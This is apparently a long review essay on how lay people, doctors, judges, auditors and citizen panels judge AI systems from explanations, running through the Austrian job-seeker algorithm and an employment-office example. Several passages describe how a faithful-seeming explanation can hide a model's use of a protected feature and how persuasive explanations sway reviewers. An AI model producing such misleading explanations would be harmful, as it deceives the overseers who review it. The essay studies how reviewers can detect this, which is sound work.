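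The fact-checking experiment found no such effect. Mean confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 with neither (p = 0.652). If explanations made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about two times in three. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment, so it does not count as a second null result.

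The two findings are compatible. Warren and colleagues compared separate groups of people and chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a shift as small as the one among the students. Their participants also rated their confidence in a different kind of decision, and someone can be very confident that a claim needs more research while having no idea whether it is true.

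Explanations may also change what people look at. Without an explanation, 83% of the fact-checkers opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who had one. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly reports, based on eye tracking, that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, without significantly changing their confidence or how much advice they accepted. In a deployment review, the equivalent would be reading the seller's explanation instead of the test results.

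People's initial confidence also predicts whether they will change their minds. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, the least confident students adopted it 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9% of the time. Spillner and colleagues likewise found that people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to abandon it. Writing down a view before reading the seller's explanation, as the apartment experiments suggest, might therefore protect a reviewer from a persuasive but wrong account. It might also make a mistaken first view harder to change.

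Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the most confident human judges of AI debates were right less than half the time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People can quickly tell whether they know a country's capital, but it is much harder to tell what a complete explanation of a crossbow would include. People who can name a device's visible parts often assume they know how the parts work together.

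Feature attributions could easily produce this illusion, because they list the features and give each one a number. A reviewer who remembers from the earlier Shapley example that age lowers the score by 10 points knows a simple fact about the scorer, but doesn't know that the effect of age depends on how long the client has been unemployed.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion directly in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants imagined lending money through a website and saw 16 loan requests. Each request came with an AI's prediction of the default risk and coloured shading that showed the Shapley value of each fact. The AI combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody could have worked out its full behaviour from 16 cases.

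In a study by Chromik and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings of how well they understood an AI after being tested on it. The researchers concluded that non-technical users are prone to overestimating their understanding when they rely on Shapley explanations. The drop in ratings suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a hard test can also lower the confidence of people who understood a system reasonably well.

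The admissions experiment shows that people can also underrate what they have learned. A bar chart of how the algorithm works improved quiz scores but did not significantly raise self-rated understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have shown people how complex the algorithm is. If so, an explanation could be better even if it leaves reviewers less sure.

Before giving a verdict, the head of the employment office could test whether their understanding of the scorer is an illusion. They would write down how the scorer treats a returning carer, predict the scores of ten real clients, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. Large errors would show that they had not understood the scorer, however clear the explanation seemed.

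### From following advice to approving a system

The 73.3% from the student experiment is not an estimate of how often text would lead an office to approve a bad system, because a participant who switches to a wrong suggestion makes only one bad prediction, while approving a faulty scorer affects every client it scores.

Persuasive text could still affect approval indirectly if reviewers judge a system by spot-checking its outputs. Suppose a reviewer reads the files of 20 returning carers, for whom the scorer is wrong 60% of the time. About 12 of the forecasts will be wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer would recognise eight of those errors unaided. If persuasive text leads the reviewer to drop 73% of those objections, about two remain, and the scorer seems to be wrong only 10% of the time. The office can avoid this problem by comparing forecasts for past clients with what happened to them,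 because that check doesn't depend on whether a forecast sounds reasonable.

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) comes closer to the judgement a reviewer makes, because its participants assessed what a system that answered questions about pictures could do. The researchers secretly altered some of the pictures the system received, while participants always saw the originals in full colour. Participants then judged the system's competence and its abilities, including whether it could recognise colours. Even in this simple case, they had difficulty using its written explanations to judge those abilities accurately. The researchers did not ask participants whether the system should be put into use.

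Reviewers also have a choice like the one in the fact-checking experiment, since an office can ask for more tests instead of approving a scorer. For that decision, uncertainty about the system's error rate is more useful than uncertainty about a single answer. A seller who tested the scorer on 100 returning carers and found it right for 40 of them should report an accuracy of 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. With only 10 carers, the margin would be about 30 points, and the office would have good reason to ask for a larger test.

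## How lay people, subject experts and professional auditors differ

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students. Real reviewers often know a lot about medicine, law or accounting. This knowledge could help them notice that a system relies on the wrong thing, but it could also make them too quick to accept an explanation that matches their own reasoning.

### Doctors and students judging the same models

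Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulatory agency had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. For each model, participants classified one image themselves, then saw a heat map explaining the model's answer and a score for the map's faithfulness. They rated the model on a five-point scale from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2). The researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate.

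The team used imaginary models so that they could vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. They drew each heat map in Adobe Illustrator to highlight either the part of the image an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. They gave each map a faithfulness score close to 1 or close to 0, representing the share of slightly altered images on which the simple formula behind the map gives roughly the same output as the model. In each task, participants saw four models, one for each combination.

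The main task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors and students could differ on that task because of anything that sets the two groups apart, so the team added two butterfly tasks. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarchs from females, which made the students the experts. They taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species, and expected the two groups to respond alike.

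The table shows how much each change in the heat map raised the average recommendation. Asterisks mark the effects that Han and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Change in the heat map | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Students, butterfly sexes (taught) | Doctors, butterfly sexes (not taught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From implausible to plausible, high faithfulness | 1.81* | 0.23 | 1.50* | −0.10 |
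| From implausible to plausible, low faithfulness | 1.11* | 0.00 | 1.05* | 0.25 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, plausible map | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, implausible map | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

There is strong evidence that experts follow plausibility. Among people who knew the subject, plausibility raised recommendations by 0.95 to 1.81 points in all eight comparisons, including four for monarchs and viceroys. The paper's appendix gives the same test statistics (5.78 and 4.50) for doctors on X-rays and for doctors on monarchs and viceroys, although the average effects differ. One pair is probably a copying mistake, but the other six comparisons alone would support the conclusion.

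Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, the one for doctors looking at butterflies. On X-rays, faithfulness changed the students' trust by 0.32 and 0.09 points, neither significantly. When the map was plausible, faithfulness changed the doctors' trust more than the students', although the effect on doctors (p = 0.0026) also missed the significance threshold.

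The paper misprints the significance threshold as 0.0001. The team divided the usual 0.05 by the 36 tests they ran, which gives about 0.0014, and the asterisks in the paper match the correct figure. The one significant effect of faithfulness on lay people has a p-value of 0.00077, so it would have failed the printed threshold.

The lay group may also have known more than the team intended. Han and colleagues write that they kept only lay participants who had misclassified all four images, but the students' X-ray averages fit a group of all 22 students. A person guessing between two diagnoses would get all four wrong only one time in 16.

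The doctors' reliance on plausibility was only partly a mistake, though Han and colleagues treat it as a bias. If a map is faithful and highlights the wrong part of the lung, a doctor should count that against the model. The mistake was to react in much the same way to maps with very low faithfulness scores, which reveal almost nothing about the model. The doctors' reaction to those maps was only about two fifths weaker, at 1.11 points instead of 1.81.

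A faithful explanation may not be a good reason for a lay reviewer to recommend a model, because it can reveal a bad model as easily as a good one. A student who can't read X-rays may know that a map accurately shows what the model relied on without knowing whether it reveals a fault in the model.

Like the doctors, an experienced caseworker at the employment office could easily accept the plausible explanation that hides the closed branch's code. The doctors at least had a score warning them that a map was unreliable, and a seller may not supply one. How often experts would approve a bad system is unknown, because the imaginary models had no correct verdict and each participant saw only one image per model.

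### How people with and without AI training read numbers

Technical knowledge can mislead people too. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

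Participants watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, chosen by the same algorithm, and differed only in how they explained them. One robot gave reasons in ordinary sentences. The second just announced its moves ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was and contained no information about why one move was better than another. Participants then ranked the robots on qualities such as intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings.

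The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Many assumed that the numbers came from a formula and would help them debug the robot, but few worked out what the numbers meant. The people without AI training preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence. Some took their confusion about the numbers as a sign of the robot's ability. One wrote that "because I could not understand" its output, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

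Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. A separate system produced plausible reasons that a person might give for the same move, so they could sound right without reflecting how the algorithm chose the move.

The participants didn't decide whether anyone should use the robots. Because ties weren't allowed, they also had to rank robots that performed equally well. The two groups differed in more than AI training, since one was made up of students and the other of paid online workers. Still, a reviewer could make either mistake with a page of feature attributions, by trusting the numbers because they look technical or by assuming a colleague with more training could make sense of them.

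Background can also affect how people read an accuracy figure. Ehsan and colleagues cite field research in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of overall performance, while data scientists looked at the types of error behind it. Such an analyst might see the employment scorer's 85% accuracy as a good result without asking whom the errors affect.

### Judges reading about defendants who don't exist

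An expert may not realise that a counterfactual explanation describes the model. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) listened to eight sitting judges in two American states think aloud while deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges had served for 16 years on average, and their courts already used the study's tool, the Public Safety Assessment.

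The tool uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Local rules turn these scores into a recommendation. The researchers based the fictional defendants on real case records. After each decision, they showed the judge small differences in the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation, such as one fewer missed court date.

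The judges almost always took these changes as new facts. One judge who saw a version with one missed court date instead of two thought the defendant's record had been updated. Others were confused because some changes made the recommendation stricter and others made it more lenient, and the changes could not both be true of the same person. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them.

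After the first four judges, the team added a live presentation with examples of how to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all of the next four could explain counterfactuals correctly, but they used them no more than the first four had.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training caused the judges' difficulty. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, such as whether a more careful driver would have avoided an injury, but they don't ask what would have happened if the defendant had been somebody with a different past.

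Ignoring the counterfactuals was arguably reasonable when deciding on release, because the model's sensitivity doesn't change the person in court. A reviewer deciding whether to deploy the model, however, needs to know about that sensitivity. One judge came close to reading the explanations this way, saying that a large jump after one small change would raise doubts about the underlying maths and prompt questions. The head of the employment office could likewise ask why a forklift licence should raise a client's score from 30 to 55. The study had only eight judges and didn't ask them about deployment, so it can't show how many reviewers would think to ask such questions.

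The judges' accounts also suggest that interviews may not reliably show how people use a tool. Two judges who said they relied mainly on the details of a case also described deferring to the tool, one when its recommendation was at either extreme and the other for consistency. Another said that judges had been asked to follow the recommendations during what was effectively a pilot programme.

### What working reviewers did

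Researchers have rarely followed professionals through the review of a whole system. Jiang and Senge (2021) describe one such review in *On Two XAI Cultures*, at an American consumer lender where one of them spent eight months as an intern. The lender's machine learning team had built a model to approve or deny credit applications. Its compliance and legal teams reviewed each version before deployment. Nobody on those two teams had a degree in science or engineering, and all but two members had postgraduate law degrees.

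The teams most often consulted these documents:

- a table comparing approval rates for different protected groups, such as those defined by race or gender
- a list of the facts the model used
- a ranking of those facts by their overall importance
- simplified versions of technical explanations, including LIME and Shapley values
- a list of individual applications, some chosen at random and others where human credit staff had overturned the decision

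If the reviewers decided a feature created a legal risk or the model disadvantaged a protected group, the developers changed the model and the review started again. The developers themselves also used technical explanations to find the source of a problem. The lender eventually deployed the model.

These reviewers had a better view of the system than participants in most experiments, because they saw group results as well as individual cases. Jiang and Senge illustrate the group table with an invented example in which one group's approval rate is 6.2% and the baseline is 7.2%, a ratio of 0.87. Such a table would show unequal approval rates but might not show unequal accuracy. If the employment scorer gave returning carers favourable forecasts as often as everyone else, their ratio would be 1, even if 60% of those forecasts were wrong.

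Jiang and Senge call the deployment successful, but they don't report how often the reviewers sent the model back or whether they missed any faults. Their case is good evidence of what compliance and legal staff used at one firm, but not of whether the explanations led them to the right verdict or whether the group table alone would have been enough.

One experiment also studied professional auditors, although it concerned an AI's advice and not its deployment. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client had set aside $28 million too little for insurance claims. Some managers learned that the evidence came from a valuation specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The accompanying memo explained the methods and assumptions either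 briefly or in detail. The managers then proposed a correction to the client's accounts, and a larger correction meant they relied more on the evidence.

With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from the human specialist. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the specialist, so the difference largely disappeared. Commerford and Holman interpret this to mean that auditors judge evidence by its source when they have little other information, and by its content when they know more.

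That would be an improvement, but the experiment didn't include a version in which the AI was wrong. The detailed memo might also have made managers rely more on a faulty AI, as fuller explanations did with members of the public in the FCA's credit card experiment.

Auditors' record with human specialists gives some reason for concern. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research in which auditors often failed to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's estimate, and sometimes only scanned the memo for its conclusion. An auditor who read a seller's 40-page report this way would learn what the seller had concluded about the scorer, but not whether the tests supported that conclusion.

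### What reviewers say they need

Financial supervisors ask for much more information than the explanations in these experiments provided. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people at two Dutch supervisory authorities and three banks about AI for consumer credit, credit risk and detecting money laundering. They listed ten kinds of information that an explanation could draw on, ranging from the reasons for a particular result to the people accountable for the system.

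The supervisors considered all ten items of information relevant for all three uses. When the banks said what they thought supervisors would want, their answers included between four and ten of these items. Two of the banks' five sets of answers left out the system's accuracy, and three left out the reasons for a particular result. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that the banks may have understood the regulations differently. If sellers of other systems also guess what reviewers want, a reviewer who doesn't specify it could receive a file that lacks important information.

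Calling a document relevant takes a supervisor no effort, however, so the answers don't show which documents supervisors would read or which would change their minds. The same interviews are more informative about existing practice. Before a bank can get approval for a new credit risk model, it must run the model in parallel for at least three years without relying on it, so approval depends partly on a track record, which an explanation can't replace. For money laundering, one supervisor accepted any type of AI that the bank could properly explain, but decided case by case whether an explanation was sufficient.

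More recent publications mostly set out what supervisors want or plan to do. In December 2024, Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, named explainability as a key point for banks, according to CDBF's legal commentary *Explainability of an AI system*. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, discusses how regulators could respond when banks use models that are hard to explain.

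Supervisors may soon have tools for examining such models themselves. *Project Noor*, a BIS Innovation Hub page about a joint project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA, describes a planned prototype that would let supervisors check a bank's model for transparency, fairness and robustness. The project was still under way in August 2025. A shortage of skilled staff may be another obstacle. S&P Global interviewed senior officials at six financial supervisory authorities between December 2025 and March 2026 about their own use of AI, and reported talent shortages and problems with data and infrastructure.

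Notified bodies have published guidance for medical devices that focuses on manufacturers' processes. ECA Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* describes a 28-page questionnaire from November 2024 that sets requirements for processes at every stage of a device's life but none for the product itself. An assessor using only this questionnaire could complete it without seeing an explanation of any output. The questionnaire doesn't show how assessors reach a verdict in practice.

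Damen and colleagues recommend that internal auditors use explanations to check transparency, human oversight and fairness under the EU AI Act. They argue that explanations must be clear, reliable and actionable to be useful for this, but they did not test their advice on auditors.

Better explanations might not remove some auditors' doubts about AI tools. Yamoah (2026) reports a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools could undermine professional judgement. Yamoah, who co-wrote a study of highly experienced auditors, argues that their aversion to AI-supported advice comes more from a threat to their professional identity than from fear of technology or the immaturity of the tools. If so, a clearer explanation of how a tool works would not address the main cause of their aversion.

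People who must act on an audit want to know about the audit as well as the system. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports a study in which four responsible AI practitioners thought aloud as they looked at records of audits done with help from AI agents. The practitioners needed to know what the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce its findings, and how the agents had contributed. The employment office, for example, would ask how many returning carers the auditor had tested and whether the office could repeat the test on its own files.

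No published experiment appears to have measured how often working regulators or notified bodies correctly judge a whole AI system. The FCA, which has already tested explanations on the public, could do this by asking its supervisors to review several lending models, some with planted defects.

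## How panels of lay people decide on a public AI system

Citizens rarely vote on whether a public body may use an AI system. In *Better Together* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues staged such a vote with 43 people with no technical knowledge of machine learning. Thirty-one deliberated in eight groups of three to five, and the other 12 worked alone. They all judged a whole system, including how staff would use it, so the study is closer to a deployment review than most experiments on explanations. The study is small and mainly qualitative, and the researchers did not intend its numbers to support wider statistical claims.

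### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

The system was the real Austrian counterpart of the scorer in the employment-office example. A private company developed it for the public employment service, the AMS, to predict clients' chances of finding work. It uses 12 facts about a client, including age group, gender, education, citizenship, health, the local job market and work history. Another, caring duties, counts only for women.

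The calculation is a logistic regression. The system starts at 0.1, adds a positive or negative weight for each fact, and converts the total x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A client whose weights are all zero, such as an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, has a 52% chance. In one of the study's worked examples, a total of −0.77 gives a chance of about 32%.

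The result puts each client in one of three groups. Clients in the high group have more than a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven, and mostly get advice. Clients in the low group have less than a 25% chance of working for six months within two years, and get help stabilising their lives. Everyone else is in the medium group, which gets most of the training. Counsellors could overrule the system but had to give a reason.

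The AMS never put the system into use. Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. Counsellors would have had to use the system from January 2021, according to a ruling by the supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the system complied with data protection law because counsellors kept the final say (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). By then the AMS had long since deleted the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS will not revive the project.

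### What participants read

Participants read a mock newspaper article that gave the views of employers and employees. They then voted yes or no on introducing the system and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Next came the explanations, which were 36 printed sheets with a question and a short answer on each. There were nine sheets in each of four categories:

- **Data:** where the records came from and what they leave out
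- **System details:** the facts used, their weights, the accuracy and some example clients
- **Usage:** how counsellors would work with the system, and why they might trust it too much
- **Context:** the system's purpose, its political background, who is responsible and whether clients can appeal

Everyone received the basic sheets and could request more detailed ones. One of these gave the system's accuracy as 74.9% on about 172,000 past cases. It did not break this down by type of client, so participants could not check whether the system was wrong more often about women or migrants.

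Participants then answered four questions about Harald G., a fictional 49-year-old waiter with a bad knee who wants to retrain. They had to work out whether he could correct his data (yes), which group the system would put him in (low), what support he would get (stabilising) and whether he could appeal (no). The groups then had ten minutes to reach a joint decision, to which they could attach conditions. Finally, everyone voted again by anonymous ballot.

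People working alone answered 3.2 of the four questions correctly on average, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Random guessing would give about 1.7. Those working alone often calculated Harald's exact chance of finding work, while every group only estimated it. But the people working alone also had five more minutes for the questions, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with 15 of the 31 group members. Among university-educated participants, the averages were much closer, at 3.2 alone and 2.9 in groups.

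### Thirteen changed votes

| Participants | Yes votes before | Group decision | Yes votes after | Average questions right, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: retired volunteers | 1 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Group B: civil society staff and volunteers | 3 of 4 | No | 0 of 4 | 2.3 |
| Group C: job counsellors and a trainer | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 | 1.3 |
| Group D: former job-seekers | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 | 2.7 |
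| Group E: job-seekers | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 | 1.3 |
| Group F: job-seekers | 4 of 5 | No | 3 of 5 | 1.6 |
| Group G: managers and advisers | 2 of 4 | No | 1 of 4 | 2.3 |
| Group H: job trainers and colleagues | 0 of 5 | No | 0 of 5 | 4.0 |
| People working alone | 4 of 12 | – | 2 of 12 | 3.2 |

Seven of the eight groups rejected the system, but the explanations probably had little effect on the overall result. After reading only the newspaper article, 29 of the 43 participants had already voted no, and four of the seven rejecting groups had been unanimous. Thirteen people later changed their votes, seven from yes to no and six from no to yes, so the number of yes votes only fell from 14 to 13.

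Confidence rose for 20 people, stayed the same for 15 and fell for eight. Self-rated understanding rose for 12 people and fell for 11, although many participants said they understood the system better than before. Schmude and colleagues suggest that the sheets gave people a clearer idea of how much there was to know, and that people rated their understanding against that.

The two participants who requested the most sheets also lost the most confidence, two points each. One switched to no, partly because they still didn't know how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with the system. The other kept voting no but could imagine a three-month pilot with a selected group. That view might be the most useful thing a panel could tell an employment office, but a yes-or-no ballot can't record it.

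A group's decision could also differ from its members' own views. In Group F, four of the five members began in favour of the system and three still voted yes at the end, but the group rejected it. Schmude and colleagues do not explain why. Across the seven groups that rejected the system, seven of the 27 members voted for it in the anonymous ballot soon afterwards.

### Two groups that moved in opposite directions

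In Group B, one member was sceptical but still in favour because the system could take some work off the staff. Another, a social counsellor, first voted yes for the same reason but turned against the system after seeing the weights. The counsellor objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women, which the first member called strong arguments. The counsellor added that the system gave Harald credit for an apprenticeship that was no use for his retraining. When a third member asked what the real benefit would be, a fourth replied that the system would give staff a structure for sorting clients quickly. The group decided against the system, and all three members who had begun in favour, including the one who gave that reply, changed their votes.

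Group A spent most of its time on the data sheets and paid less attention to the weights, although everyone had access to the basic sheet on them. One member preferred a system that makes mistakes to a counsellor who dislikes you. Another thought such systems were coming "whether we like it or not". Both decided on yes, and the second told the other two that they could tip the scales. One of them agreed, "not because I've changed my mind", but to reach an overall solution. The other said yes while leaning towards no. All four then voted yes in the anonymous ballot, including three who had initially opposed the system.

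Both groups had access to the same sheets, but in Group B somebody read the weights, saw a problem and argued about it. Groups often divided the reading to save time, so the panel might learn of a fault described on one sheet only if the person reading that sheet recognised it and spoke up. The counsellor in Group B thought splitting up the sheets was not enough. A panel that depends on one member can also be misled by that member, and Schmude and colleagues ask how the discussion would have gone if the counsellor had argued in favour.

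Group A's decision looks like conformity, at least for the two members who said yes with reservations. Schmude and colleagues don't go as far as calling it groupthink, because members voiced their doubts and did not pretend to be unanimous. The members were also retired and felt that the system wouldn't affect them, which may have made it easier to give way. Pressure to agree did not have the same effect in Groups C, D and E, where one member of each group switched to yes in the anonymous ballot just after the group had decided no.

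The job-seekers in Groups E and F had the most to lose from a bad system but got little from the explanations. They averaged 1.5 correct answers, no better than guessing. One said they were "too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to court letters, in which they understood each word but not the context. Some stopped contributing to the discussion. Schmude and colleagues recommend using simpler language and designing explanations with the people affected. They also suggest assigning someone to argue the opposing side, but they did not test any of these measures.

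### Why the votes have no answer key

Unlike judgments about a planted defect, the votes on the Austrian system cannot be scored as right or wrong, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether to use the system.

The weights that shocked the counsellor are a good example. One sheet compared Michael and Sabine, both 34-year-old parents with an apprenticeship and a job in production. The system gave Michael a 66% chance, which put him in the high group, and Sabine a 59% chance, which put her in the medium group. Sabine would therefore have had better access to training. For a woman near the lower threshold, the same weights could mean losing that access. A panel can get these facts right or wrong, but it must also decide whether a public service should use gender to allocate help at all.

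Group D had a similar disagreement. One member wanted the system to make a first assessment from unalterable facts, which a counsellor would then build on, and pointed out that human decisions are always subjective. Another replied that there are no unalterable facts in this area. More information about the system would not have settled that argument. The 2025 court ruling doesn't settle it either, since a lawful system can still be a bad idea.

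Researchers could at least check whether the factual beliefs behind a vote were correct. Group A's members averaged 1.3 correct answers, which is a better reason to doubt their decision than the fact that they voted yes.

Because no group deliberated without the sheets, the study also can't show that explanations caused the changes. Participants might have changed their minds after any discussion, or because the researchers asked twice. The practice questions about Harald may also have influenced them. He has just finished caring for his mother and is keen to start again, but the system gives him a poor chance and he can't appeal. A panel that practised on a client whom the system had helped might have been more favourable. To separate these influences, researchers could randomly assign some groups to deliberate with only the newspaper article, and vary the practice case among the others.

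### Two citizens' juries on the value of explanations

Two British citizens' juries considered a different question and had five days to hear expert witnesses and deliberate, whereas the groups in the Austrian study had about 40 minutes with the explanations. A health research centre and the ICO jointly commissioned the juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, in early 2019, according to the Jefferson Center, which helped to design and run them. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

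The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. In each of four scenarios, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B gave partial explanations and was as accurate as an expert. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanations.

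| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors clearly preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, they wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias in the system. However, a kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke about the medical scenarios, while people who would use the systems spoke about the other two. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

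The composition of the jury may have mattered too. Both juries had the same materials and presentations, and they voted similarly in three scenarios. But on recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly, six for each system. If all 36 had voted independently, chance would produce a gap this large in support for System B only about 2% of the time. One such gap is less surprising across four scenarios, and jurors who have talked for days do not vote independently. Still, an organisation that convened only the Coventry jury would have found a much clearer public preference than one that convened only the Manchester jury.

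These votes do not show that lay reviewers don't need explanations. The organisers told jurors how accurate each system was, and jurors had no reason to suspect that this accuracy depended on a spurious signal. In a real review, people may need an explanation to judge whether a system will be as accurate in use as it was in testing. The jurors also couldn't reject all three systems, so they chose between them without deciding whether any was good enough.

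### Community auditors working alone

In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people recruited on Prolific assessed public systems individually, without discussing them or voting on deployment. The paper reports 110 participants in its summary but 130 where it describes their backgrounds. Each person read about up to three systems, such as one that allocates housing or detects immigration fraud. For each system, they rated how risky a mistake would be from 1 to 5 and selected the groups it might harm.

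Jackson and colleagues conclude that people without expertise can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones. The evidence is statistically strong, but the effect is small. Each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale raised participants' ratings by 0.14 on average, so the difference between the lowest and highest severity was little more than half a point. Participants rated a tool for evaluating teaching materials at 4.0 and the housing system at 3.9, although the researchers had rated their severity at 1 and 5 respectively.

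About 37% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, some of whom saw more risk in everything. A small panel could therefore be strict or lenient because of who was on it. Participants' gender, age, income, education and minority status did not reliably predict their ratings, so choosing a panel that matches the population on those traits might not prevent this.

When asked who might be harmed, 81.5% of participants picked at least one group that the researchers had also listed. This was easy to do, because participants chose from a ready-made list and could tick several groups. They had also watched a video about AI bias and seen a worked example by a fictional social worker. On average, they found only 52% of the groups the researchers expected. They were good at recognising risks linked to race or national origin, but when the researchers expected harm linked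 to parental status, they picked it only 29% of the time. A panel reviewing the employment scorer might think of migrants but overlook parents returning to work.

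## How a reviewer can check that an explanation is true

Most participants in these experiments could not check the explanations they read, but the head of the employment office sometimes can. If an explanation implies what scores particular clients will get, someone can run those clients through the scorer and compare the results with the explanation.

### Fidelity

Fidelity, a common measure of faithfulness, is the share of cases in which an explanation correctly predicts the model's output. It can be measured only for explanations that produce predictions, such as a decision rule or the simple formula behind a LIME explanation, and not for a bare list of important features.

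Suppose the scorer gives a low score to every member of a minority group and a high score to everyone else. The seller's explanation is that it gives low scores to people who live in one district. The office has 100 applicants:

| | Lives in the district | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the group | 38 | 2 |
| Does not belong to the group | 3 | 57 |

The explanation predicts the right score for the 38 group members in the district and for the 57 other people outside it, so its fidelity is 95%. It is wrong for the remaining five applicants. Two get a low score when it predicts a high one, and three get a high score when it predicts a low one.

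The 95 matching cases give the reviewer no reason to believe that the scorer uses district, because a scorer that uses group membership would give those people the same scores. Only the other five can show which one the scorer uses, so a reviewer should ask for tests on cases like them. As with the branch code, a random selection of files might not include any, but a reviewer who asks for group members living outside the district could find the problem in the first file.

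Sometimes no real applicant's file can show that an explanation has left out a feature the model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still omit the feature that would make people distrust the model, because it uses a correlated feature instead. A tester then has to invent applicants, for example by copying a real file, changing only the applicant's group and running it through the model again. If the score changes, the seller's explanation is at best incomplete.

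That test doesn't work if the files have no entry for the group. A model can still use the group without that entry. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that a model can infer someone's gender from the name on a CV, or from a combination of features such as their browsing history. To check for this, the tester would have to compare real group members with similar people outside the group.

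Even a true explanation can describe an unacceptable system. If the scorer did use district, it would still give low scores to 38 of the 40 group members and only 3 of the 60 other applicants. Fidelity also doesn't show whether the model's predictions are correct. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that simple models could closely reproduce a neural network's predictions but, in several cases, predicted real outcomes less well than basic models trained directly on the data.

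### What an average can hide

Whether a fidelity of 95% is good depends on what a much cruder explanation would achieve. If a scorer gave low scores to only 5 clients in 100, the explanation "everyone gets a high score" would also have a fidelity of 95%, even though it doesn't explain why any client got their score.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares each explanation with a simple reference:

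skill = 1 − (explanation's disagreement with the model) / (reference's disagreement with the model).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the explanation does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. In the district example, the crude reference "everyone gets a high score" is wrong for 40 applicants and the district explanation is wrong for five, so the explanation's skill is 1 − 5/40, or 0.875. On the five telling cases, the reference is wrong for two and the district explanation is wrong for all five, so its skill is 1 − 5/2, or −1.5.

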